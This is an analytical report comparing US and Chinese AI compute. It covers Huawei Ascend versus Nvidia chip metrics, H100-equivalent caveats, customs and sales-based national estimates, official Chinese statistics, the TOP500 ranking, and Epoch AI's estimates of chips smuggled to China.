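The total matches Epoch AI's published figure of 880,000, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Sources disagree about the 910C's exact speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a range of 780 to 800 teraFLOP/s, and other work from Epoch AI uses 752, but the total varies only between 868,000 and 888,000 across these values. The speed of the older 910B is much less certain, at 280 to 400 teraFLOP/s.

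Huawei's new Ascend 950 counts for a third less compute than the 910C it replaces. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this because SMIC, which makes more of these dies than before, would have produced too many defective ones at the larger size. A forecast that assumed each new Ascend was faster than the last would have overestimated Huawei's output.

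The choice of format matters more than the exact speed. A developer who trains in FP8 gets the format's full speed on an H100 but has to use FP16 on a 910C. For that job, a 910C is worth 0.39 of an H100 (0.78 ÷ 1.979), half its value in the table, and Huawei's total drops to 710,000. The penalty is smaller for inference with 8-bit whole numbers, where You and colleagues assume the 910C runs about twice as fast as in FP16.

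In FP4, the 950 reaches 2 petaFLOP/s, about as fast as the H100 in FP8, the H100's shortest format, so it looks equal to a full H100 for models that work in FP4. But Nvidia's B300, from the later Blackwell generation, reaches 13.5 petaFLOP/s in FP4, nearly seven times the H100's FP8 speed. An H100e figure based on FP8 therefore understates both chips' speed for FP4 inference, and it understates the B300's more than the 950's.

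### Memory bandwidth and price

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic circuits each second. Its effect is clearest when a model writes an answer. Suppose a chip must read 40 gigabytes of parameters at each step to produce one token for every user it is serving. A 950PR, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, can do at most 40 steps a second. The limit is about 82 for an H100, 100 for a 950DT and 200 for a B300. The 950PR and 950DT have the same value in H100e despite this difference in speed.

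Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the other part of inference, in which the model reads the user's prompt. The chip can process all the words of the prompt together, so it does more arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to the cheap kind in phones and laptops, which Chinese factories can make in quantity. This would let Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which benefits most from it.

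The B300 and the 950DT show how far the measures can diverge:

| Measure | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP4 | 13.5 petaFLOP/s | 2 petaFLOP/s | 6.75 |
| H100e | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes/s | 4 terabytes/s | 2 |
| FP4 speed per dollar | 0.34 gigaFLOP/s × 1,000 | 0.10 gigaFLOP/s × 1,000 | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes/s | 0.2 gigabytes/s | 1 |

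*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists an FP16 speed of 2,500 teraFLOP/s for the B300, and the chip's H100e value here is based on that figure. The prices, about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, come from Epoch AI. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT, so the tie on bandwidth per dollar depends on a guess. If the 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would offer 50% more bandwidth per dollar. Buyers also pay for servers, networking and electricity, and weaker chips need more of all three.

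Blablová and Rahman calculate that Huawei's 910B and Nvidia's H100 offered about the same FP16 speed per dollar at their original prices of $16,000 and $44,000. The 910B was still the worse choice for large jobs because it had half the H100's memory bandwidth and slower links to other chips.

Huawei's whole 2026 output looks better by this measure too. Dividing each chip's memory bandwidth by the H100's 3.3 terabytes per second gives 0.48 for the 950PR, 1.2 for the 950DT and 0.97 for the 910C. Multiplying these ratios by the unit numbers above gives a total of about 1.17 million H100s' worth of bandwidth. Epoch AI's figures imply about 21 million for Nvidia. H100e therefore understates Huawei's strength at generating answers by a factor of about 1.4, because bandwidth is usually the limit there. The correction hardly applies to training, which depends more on arithmetic.

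### The 300-exaflop comparison

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), made a misleading comparison by mixing units. It estimated that five American AI companies would have 2.21 million H100s by the end of 2024. At 4 petaFLOP/s each, those chips would total 8,840 exaFLOP/s, about 30 times the 300 exaFLOP/s that China's national computing network was supposed to reach in 2025.

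The multiplication is correct, but 4 petaFLOP/s is the H100's sparse FP8 speed, the highest figure available for the chip. CSIS does not say which number format the Chinese target uses. Toomas Hanso of the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia reports the target as 300 exaFLOP/s in FP32 (*More Than Meets the AI*, 2025). Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 teraFLOP/s in ordinary FP32, a sixtieth of the speed CSIS used.

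| Format | One H100 (petaFLOP/s) | 2.21 million H100s (exaFLOP/s) | Ratio to 300 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, sparse | 4 | 8,840 | 29 |
| FP8, dense | 1.979 | 4,370 | 15 |
| FP16, dense | 0.989 | 2,190 | 7.3 |
| FP32 | 0.067 | 148 | 0.5 |

If Hanso is right about the format, only the FP32 row uses the same unit on both sides, and it makes China's target twice as large as the American companies' total. That would be just as wrong a picture of AI compute, because the Chinese target covers a whole country's computing capacity, while the American figure covers only five companies' AI chips. Hanso counts 633 very large and large data centers in China in 2023, but only 60 "intelligent computing centres", the kind built for AI. An ordinary server can add a fair amount to an FP32 total and still be of little use for training a language model, whereas AI chips devote most of their silicon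 to short formats.

Converting the 300 exaFLOP/s target into FP16 or H100e requires knowing which machines it includes, because the ratio between FP32 and FP16 speed varies by chip. The target therefore can't be used to measure the AI compute gap. CSIS counted about three times as many AI chips in the United States as in China at the end of 2025. The ratio it gets from exaflops is ten times as large, but its chip count treats weak and strong chips as equal.

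### Large systems built from weaker chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker individual chips by connecting more of them. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk described competition as moving from "chip vs chip to system vs system". Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one. The Huawei system has a combined FP16 speed of about 300 petaFLOP/s, compared with 180 for a rack of B300s, and about twice the total memory bandwidth. However, it uses more than five times as many chips, as well as more electricity and floor space.

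A larger system does not add to the H100e total, which already includes every chip in the system, but it can change how much time the chips waste waiting for each other's results.

In an NVL72 with Blackwell chips, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, even when all 72 are sending at once. Traffic that leaves the rack slows to 100 gigabytes per second per chip, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside. CloudMatrix 384 gives each chip 400 gigabytes per second, but it maintains that speed across all 384 chips.

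Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger, and Huawei planned to ship it in the last quarter of 2026. It connects 8,192 chips, with 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. At that size Huawei cannot give every chip a clear path to every other, so it uses a communication hierarchy. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Each chip can send about 1 terabyte per second into the network, according to Huawei, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei has not published the figures needed to tell whether it does, such as how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other.

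Comparing 8,192 chips with 72 exaggerates Huawei's advantage. A full SuperPoD has about 4,100 H100e, as much as 23 racks of B300s, so the fair comparison is with 23 racks joined over Nvidia customers' slower outside network. Huawei's design could still perform better if its long-distance links carry more than 100 gigabytes per second for each chip under load, but without measurements this is only a possibility. Google's largest TPU systems, which connect 9,216 chips, involve the same trade-off. Their performance also depends on where the chips sit in the network and how engineers spread the work across them.

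The SuperPoD should work best for the mixture-of-experts models that many Chinese developers build. An operator can spread a model's experts, which are sub-networks, over hundreds of chips, so that each chip stores and runs fewer experts and the model can use the memory of all the chips. The chips then exchange a very large number of tiny messages, so how quickly each chip can send and receive them matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

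Jobs that regularly move large blocks of data between distant chips are a worse fit. These include much of large-scale training, where chips must combine the changes each has made to the model, unless the software can keep most of this traffic between nearby chips. H100e leaves out all of these effects. It probably overstates Huawei's performance for training on thousands of chips and may understate it for serving large mixture-of-experts models. A system this size also breaks down more often than a single rack because of its extra switches and optical parts. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-GPU rack.

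### Utilization and software

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Blablová and Rahman cite, the H100 reached 700 to 750 teraFLOP/s, or 70 to 75% of its peak, when multiplying large tables of numbers in a 16-bit format. Utilization is lower in whole training runs because they add communication, breakdowns and steps that the chip handles less efficiently.

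The best-known figure for the 910C's performance is about 60% of the H100's, from tests by DeepSeek. Blablová and Rahman take this to mean 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, or 593 teraFLOP/s. In that case the 910C reaches nearly 80% of its own peak, a larger share than the H100 reaches. But if DeepSeek compared the speeds the two chips actually reached, the 910C ran at only 420 to 450 teraFLOP/s, less than 60% of its peak. The H100e value of 0.79 would be about right on the first reading and about 30% too high on the second. The second reading seems more natural for a test of working chips, and it fits better with what developers say about Huawei's software.

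That software, called CANN, does the same job as Nvidia's CUDA. It translates a developer's program into instructions for the chip and coordinates work across many chips. CUDA is more than a decade older, and the common AI programming tools support it well. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find that CANN crashes often and is badly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their programs over. It also sent a team to DeepSeek, which tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

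Poor software hurts training more than inference. A training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and one fault can stop them all, while a failed inference server affects only the users it was serving. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. As of July 2025, every training run Huawei had disclosed on its own chips used only several thousand, whereas the largest American runs used hundreds of thousands.

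Software still matters a lot for inference. In SemiAnalysis's measurements, the same rack of Nvidia GB300s produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. That nearly fivefold difference is as large as the H100e difference between a B300 and a 950DT. Chinese engineers could therefore gain a lot from better programs without making more chips.

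A calculation with invented percentages shows how much utilization could matter for training. Suppose Nvidia's chips run at 40% of their peak in large training jobs and Huawei's at 25%. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would then do as much work as 550,000 used as efficiently as Nvidia's, and the ratio between the two companies' 2026 output would rise from 26 to 42. For inference, weaker software would similarly cancel some or all of the advantage Huawei gains from its memory bandwidth.

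Huawei is trying to reduce this handicap. The 950 can run programs written in CUDA's style, which earlier Ascends could not, and Huawei has released many parts of CANN for outside developers to improve. As export controls push more Chinese companies onto Ascend chips, their engineers will find more faults for Huawei to fix. Epoch AI considers this a plausible route to competitive software, but judges that CANN is still years behind CUDA and that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

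## Counting each country's chips: sales, ownership, customs records and official statistics

No government publishes a full list of the AI chips in its country, so researchers infer the totals from company accounts, customs declarations and announcements of new data centers. The published results range between an American lead of 13 to 1 and a Chinese lead of 39% to 31%. They differ mostly because the researchers counted different things at different times.

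### Sales and ownership

Epoch AI starts its ownership estimates with the companies that sell the chips. For Nvidia and AMD, it works from reported revenue, and it can check the Nvidia result against the company's statements about Hopper and Blackwell shipments. Google uses most of its TPUs itself, so Epoch AI relies on the financial accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figure for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's large data centers indicate a minimum number, but few analysts have published anything on the total.

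Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners, using sellers' disclosures, capital spending and press reports of large purchases. Chinese buyers are fairly easy to identify because Nvidia and AMD designed special models, such as the H20 and the MI308X, to comply with the export rules. Epoch AI assigns nearly all of these to China, along with Huawei's Ascends. It runs the whole calculation many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the middle result.

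By this method, Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. The five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. China's share, just over 5%, was smaller than any leading American company's and had been falling. American companies have kept adding compute quickly since then. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about twice what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

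Most of the sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. An error in Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total sales shifts the figures for all of Nvidia's customers in the same direction, so the ratio between two customers' figures is more reliable than either figure. This is less helpful for estimating China's computing power, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source there, at least on paper.

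The estimates also exceed the number of chips in use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips start running in a data center weeks or months later. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay would make the number of chips in use about 20% smaller than the number delivered. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, but this has little effect because recent chips make up most of the total.

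The omissions affect China more. Epoch AI's sales data cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), citing the market research firm IDC, reports that four other Chinese designers (Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon) supplied 19% of the AI chips shipped to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, or about 380,000. If those chips matched Huawei's average 2026 chip (0.59 H100e), they added about 220,000 H100e in six months, roughly two-thirds of what Huawei added, but many are probably weaker. The sales data also omit smuggled chips. Including Epoch AI's middle estimate for them would raise China's share at the end of 2025 from about 5% to 8%.

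### Customs and production records

A second method uses customs records to track chips across borders. Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of them first appear in Taiwan's export records. Chinese-made chips may never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds estimates of domestic production. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, published in October 2026, combines the trade data with these estimates and finds that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

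The American share appears to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, uses the same data to report that the United States received 60 to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) also gives 78% in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI's own summary gives only the cumulative share, 72%, so the 78% figure comes from secondhand reports.

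The yearly figures at least agree with the cumulative one. If the amount of compute added grew 2.5-fold every year, and the American share was 61.5% in each of the first three years, the average share over the whole period, weighted by compute, is 72%. A share of 78% for the latest half-year would mean that the rest of the world, including China, received 22% of new compute, compared with almost 40% before 2025.

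Customs records are hard to use for counting AI chips because officials classify goods by broad product codes. World Trade Atlas, a site that charts trade data, warns that these codes cover processors, memory and computers of all kinds and do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary PC parts. Researchers therefore have to use prices, trade routes and other evidence to judge which shipments contain AI hardware.

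Chips also pass through several countries on their way to a data center. Mexico supplies 40% of US server imports, according to Vanguardia's *Es México pieza clave del auge de la IA en Estados Unidos*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Factories in Ciudad Juárez assemble Asian parts into racks, and trucks take them to Texas. Mexico makes very few of the parts. Counting chips by the first country that imports them would therefore place a large amount of American compute in Mexico.

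Importing and exporting countries sometimes record different amounts for the same trade. China's customs office recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). A researcher using Malaysian records would therefore count most of those servers in Malaysia, although Chinese records show them entering China. Neither set of records helps to count servers that smugglers declare as something else or do not declare at all.

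Even with perfect records, this method would show only where the chips are, not who owns or uses them.

### Lists of known clusters

Before Epoch AI had sales and customs data, estimates of national shares usually came from a list of individual clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman et al., 2025) compiled public reports of these clusters and added up their computing power by country. As of March 2025, the United States had 75% of the total and China 15%.

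These are shares of the list, which the researchers estimated covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They would match the real shares only if the researchers had found the same proportion of each country's compute. If they had found 15% of American compute and 10% of Chinese compute, the true ratio of American to Chinese compute would be 3.3, not the 5 shown in the list. American companies advertise their large clusters to investors and customers, whereas Chinese companies have had good reason to keep quiet about theirs since the export controls began. The US Federal Reserve (2026) used a version of the same data that ran to July 2025 and described the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

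The result also depends on which entries an analyst keeps. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used Epoch AI's version of the list, which had grown to 786 clusters, but only 482 had a confirmed location and a performance figure. The United States had 77.6% of the computing performance of those 482 clusters and China had 10.8%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. China's lower share could reflect new American clusters, Chinese entries with missing data, or both.

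Others tend to drop such caveats when they repeat the numbers. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG, charts the United States at 75% and China at 15%, citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. It labels the figures as 2025–26 estimates and says that the United States "controls" about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute. Pilz and colleagues found those shares for March 2025, in a list that left out most of the world's clusters.

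Epoch AI now tracks the biggest sites in its Frontier AI Data Centers hub, which also covers only a minority of the world's compute. Estimates of national shares now use sales and customs data instead of the list.

### Counting chips without weighing them

The simplest method is to count chips regardless of how powerful they are. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the United States at 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China at 4.6 million, though elsewhere it gives 4.8 million for China. The ratio is about 3 to 1 with either figure.

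The customs data show how much this method overstates China's computing power. According to 何, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on lower-performance chips and is subject to export controls. The average chip in China therefore has 0.56 times the power of the world average (10 ÷ 18), while the average chip elsewhere has 1.1 times (90 ÷ 82), or about twice as much. Doubling CSIS's ratio to account for this gives about 6 to 1, close to the 7 to 1 in the customs data.

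Counts also depend on how the analyst defines an AI chip. IDC found that suppliers shipped 2 million accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026. At that rate China would add 4 million in a year, nearly as many as CSIS estimated it had in total at the end of 2025. China's stock may be growing that fast, but IDC may also include smaller chips that CSIS left out.

IDC's figure for Nvidia, 678,000 chips in those six months, is particularly hard to interpret. It was 44% lower than a year earlier but still large, given that almost no H200s reached China in that period. Most of the chips may have been older stock or weaker models that Nvidia could sell without a license. Depending on the model, they could amount to well under 200,000 H100e or more than 600,000.

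### Official Chinese statistics

Chinese agencies publish totals for "intelligent computing power", meaning capacity suited to AI. The industry ministry reported 788 exaFLOP/s for the end of June 2025 (Gu, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, 2025). The National Data Administration reported 1,590 exaFLOP/s for the end of that year (CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). An industry ministry official put the total at 2,592 exaFLOP/s for the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year (Global Times, *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world*).

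The last figure implies about 1,050 exaFLOP/s in September 2025. Capacity would then have grown by half in the final three months of 2025 and by only 63% in the next nine months. Either Chinese operators switched on an unusual amount of hardware at the end of the year, or the two agencies count different machines.

To compare these totals with other estimates, one needs to know the number format, which none of the three reports gives. For the 1,590 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, the possibilities are far apart:

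| If the official figure is in | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| FP8, dense | 0.8 million |
| FP16, dense | 1.6 million |
| FP32 | 24 million |

The official total cannot be in FP32, because it would then exceed the roughly 20 million H100e that existed worldwide at the time. FP16 is believable, because it gives a result close to Epoch AI's estimates for chips owned by Chinese companies and for smuggled chips, which add up to about 1.7 million H100e. The match may be partly luck, since the official total could include half-empty data centers and Chinese chips that Epoch AI does not track.

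Growth of 146% a year is also close to the world's pace. The amount of computing power added worldwide each year has been growing about 2.5-fold, or 150%, annually, and a stock that grows at that rate for several years roughly keeps up with the world total. The official figures therefore don't show China gaining on the United States over that year.

One claim contradicts all the others. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is often cited as the source for the claim that China has 39% of the world's intelligent computing capacity and the United States 31%. These percentages are hard to interpret without their year and method, but they can't describe the end of 2025. If China's 1,590 exaFLOP/s had been 39% of the world total, America's 31% would have been 1,264 exaFLOP/s, or about 1.3 million H100s in FP16. Google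 alone had nearly four times that. The National Data Administration also ranked China second in the world.

If the ranking is old, that would explain much of the contradiction. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, an early edition of its yearly report, compared countries when it put China's total computing power at 135 exaFLOP/s. Even if all of that had been AI capacity, it would be only 5% of what the ministry reports now. The 2022 edition appeared in November of that year, a month after the first American chip controls and before the rush to build clusters for language models. Even a correct ranking from those years would be almost no evidence of the chips in place today.

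CAICT's method could also have favored China. The early edition estimated ordinary computing power from servers. If CAICT estimated AI computing power from sales of AI servers in the same way, it could have missed chips that American companies design for themselves. Google's TPUs alone made up almost 4 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

### Why China can lead the TOP500

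In June 2026 LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and it kept first place in November. LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on the ranking's main test, compared with 1.809 for the second-place machine, El Capitan in the United States.

The test requires computers to solve a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers (FP64). Scientists need that precision to simulate weather or nuclear explosions, but AI developers use much shorter numbers. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, with 13.8 million cores in total, and has no AI chips. TOP500 reports that it came only fourth, with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, on a test that allows shorter numbers.

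That score equals the peak FP16 speed of about 8,000 H100s, or perhaps 11,000 at the speeds H100s reach in practice. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in June 2025, as well as newer Blackwell chips. LineShine would add about 1% to China's total. Tom's Hardware calls it a "genuine double-precision champion" but not a leading machine for AI training.

The ranking leaves out nearly all AI compute, because owners have to run the test and submit the result, and AI companies have little reason to do so. The 500 machines on the November list reached a combined 19.57 exaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 teraFLOP/s in FP64, so the peak speed of about 290,000 H100s equals the tested speed of the entire list. Only 27 new machines joined in November, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, as AI data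 centers took most of the new hardware.

The number of machines is no better a guide to the gap. The United States had 163 on the November TOP500 list and China had 18 (Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*). But China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the US government put several Chinese supercomputing organizations on a trade blacklist, so the list includes only the systems each country chose to enter.

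### Comparing the results

| Method | Date | What it measures | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and ownership (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Computing power owned | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | 13 |
| Customs and production records (Epoch AI) | 2022 to mid-2026 | Computing power received | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| The same records (Banyan Hill, 何) | First half of 2026 | Computing power added | 78% | Not reported | – |
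| Known clusters (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | Computing power of listed clusters | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Known clusters (Visuals for Humans) | 2025 | Same, from a longer list | 77.6% | 10.8% | 7 |
| Chip count (CSIS) | End of 2025 | Number of chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 or 4.8 million | 3 |
| Chip count (IDC) | First half of 2026 | Chips shipped to China | – | 2 million | – |
| All sources of supply (ChinaTalk) | April 2026 | Computing power used, including smuggled and rented chips | – | 2.8 million H100e, about 14% of the world total | – |
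| Official total (CCPIT) | End of 2025 | "Intelligent" computing power | – | 1,590 exaFLOP/s | – |
| Share attributed to CAICT | Unclear | "Intelligent" computing power | 31% | 39% | 0.8 |
| Supercomputers (Qazinform) | November 2026 | Machines on the TOP500 list | 163 | 18 | 9 |

The largest disagreement between credible estimates is between Epoch AI's ratios of 13 to 1 and 7 to 1, and it comes mostly from China's share. The United States has just over 70% in both, while China has 5% in the first and 10% in the second. The customs method could give China a higher share because it includes Chinese production and may count some smuggled chips that arrive as declared servers. The estimates also cover different periods, which could explain some of the gap, although the later end date of the customs data should have lowered China's share if the American share was rising.

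Which chips count as Chinese matters as much. Counting only legally bought chips gives a ratio of about 13 at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips lowers it to roughly 9, and adding rented chips as well, using ChinaTalk's total, lowers it to about 5. This last figure is a rough lower limit, because it mixes an April 2026 estimate with an end-of-2025 world total and counts some chips twice, since a Chinese company may be renting them from one of the five American owners.

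Counting chips by ownership is better for judging what a government could seize or a company could sell. The wider count is better for judging how much AI a country's developers can train and run, and by that count the American lead is smaller and less certain. Neither the CSIS count nor the CAICT share is suitable for either purpose.

These estimates measure arithmetic speed at best, which may soon understate how quickly capacity is growing. Epoch AI has begun to publish an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. If the newest chips account for the difference, American buyers, who get most of those chips, have gained more capacity than their share of H100e suggests.

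### Other countries, planned sites and American data centers abroad

China ranks second among single countries in every credible count, but it is far behind the United States and not far ahead of the rest of the world. MUFG's chart gives the European Union less than 5% and all other countries, including the Gulf states, 5% together. Those figures have the same gaps as the cluster list they are based on. In the customs data, all countries except the United States and China together have 18%, nearly twice China's share. Lists of clusters probably miss many smaller purchases in Europe and Asia that still pass through customs.

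Some of that 18% belongs to American companies. The yearly shares that Banyan Hill reports, combined with growth of 2.5-fold a year, imply that about 68% of the world's compute was in the United States at the end of 2025. The five largest American companies owned 71% of the world's compute, and xAI and CoreWeave owned additional compute. At least 3% of the world's compute would then have been American-owned but located abroad, which is more than half of what Chinese companies owned. This difference is within the margin of error of both estimates, but Epoch AI says that large American companies commonly build data centers in other countries.

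Counting those sites by owner therefore raises the American share and lowers that of the host countries. It barely changes China's share, since most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. Counting them by user would raise China's share, because Chinese companies rent some of the same foreign data centers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts such remote access at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026.

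Rankings change most when analysts include unbuilt data centers. The Federal Reserve charted planned clusters up to 2030 but left out China because too little was known about its plans. Any ranking that includes announced projects has the same problem, since it moves up countries that publicize their plans early but not China.

The United Arab Emirates, which plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, is the best example. A B300 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, and a data center needs roughly twice the power of its chips, so 5 gigawatts could run about 1.8 million B300s, or 4.5 million H100e. That is more than four times what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, and a ranking that mixed finished and planned sites would put the Emirates well ahead of China. But if the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 125 million H100e by the end of 2027, and the campus would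 be less than 4% of that. American cloud companies may also own many of the chips, in which case most of the campus would count toward the United States' total in a ranking by owner.

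## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but this figure omits smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries. Smuggling breaks American law, while renting was generally legal until November 2026. Smuggled chips have false paperwork or none, so analysts have to rely on the cases that are discovered. Rented chips may operate openly, for example in a Malaysian data center, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them under the cloud companies that own them.

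### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling, puts the total that reached China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips have to leave the legal supply chain outside China (diversion) and then be sold inside China (resale). Epoch AI estimated the volume at each step and combined the results.

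It also listed the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. American prosecutors say that people linked to the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts into 141,000 H100e. Another 111,000 H100e come from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China.

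Epoch AI first lowers this total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumes that 50 to 100% of the Supermicro servers and 0 to 100% of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It then cuts the whole list by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it raises the result to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80%, although a footnote in the study gives the upper end as 60%.

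A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that last step. The midpoints of the ranges are 106,000 H100e from Supermicro, 55,000 from Megaspeed and 30,000 from all other cases. After the 20% discount, their total is about 153,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total reaching China (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone can therefore produce almost the entire range, and there is little direct evidence for what that rate is. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. It set the rate higher than for other illicit trades because, it argues, catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That is plausible for a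 scheme like the Supermicro one, but less so for a dealer who moves a few dozen chips and stops.

The resale estimate starts from the number of dealers in China. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers can advertise and journalists can count them. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it puts between 204 and 12,000. It allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when Washington had blocked the H20 and the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled sales. It also adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. The result is a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.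 The range is wide partly because the estimates of sales per dealer differ almost 60-fold.

Averaging the two simulations gives a narrower range than either has alone because it treats their errors as unrelated. But the simulations share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and the Financial Times' $1 billion may include some of the Supermicro servers, so the uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

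Other estimates are close to Epoch AI's but aren't independent of it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, is the source of the dealer method, and it estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

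Epoch AI describes smuggled chips both as a quarter and as a third of China's compute, but it calculates the two figures differently. The quarter compares the publicly alleged cases, nearly 300,000 H100e, with the roughly 1.2 million that China bought legally or made itself. The third is Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as a share of China's whole stock of about 1.9 million, which includes smuggled chips. The alleged cases would be about a sixth of that stock. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute.

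### The Malaysian trade data

Analysts can look for signs of smuggling by comparing countries' customs records, a method that does not depend on anyone getting caught. A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear as both a Malaysian export and a Chinese import. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling.

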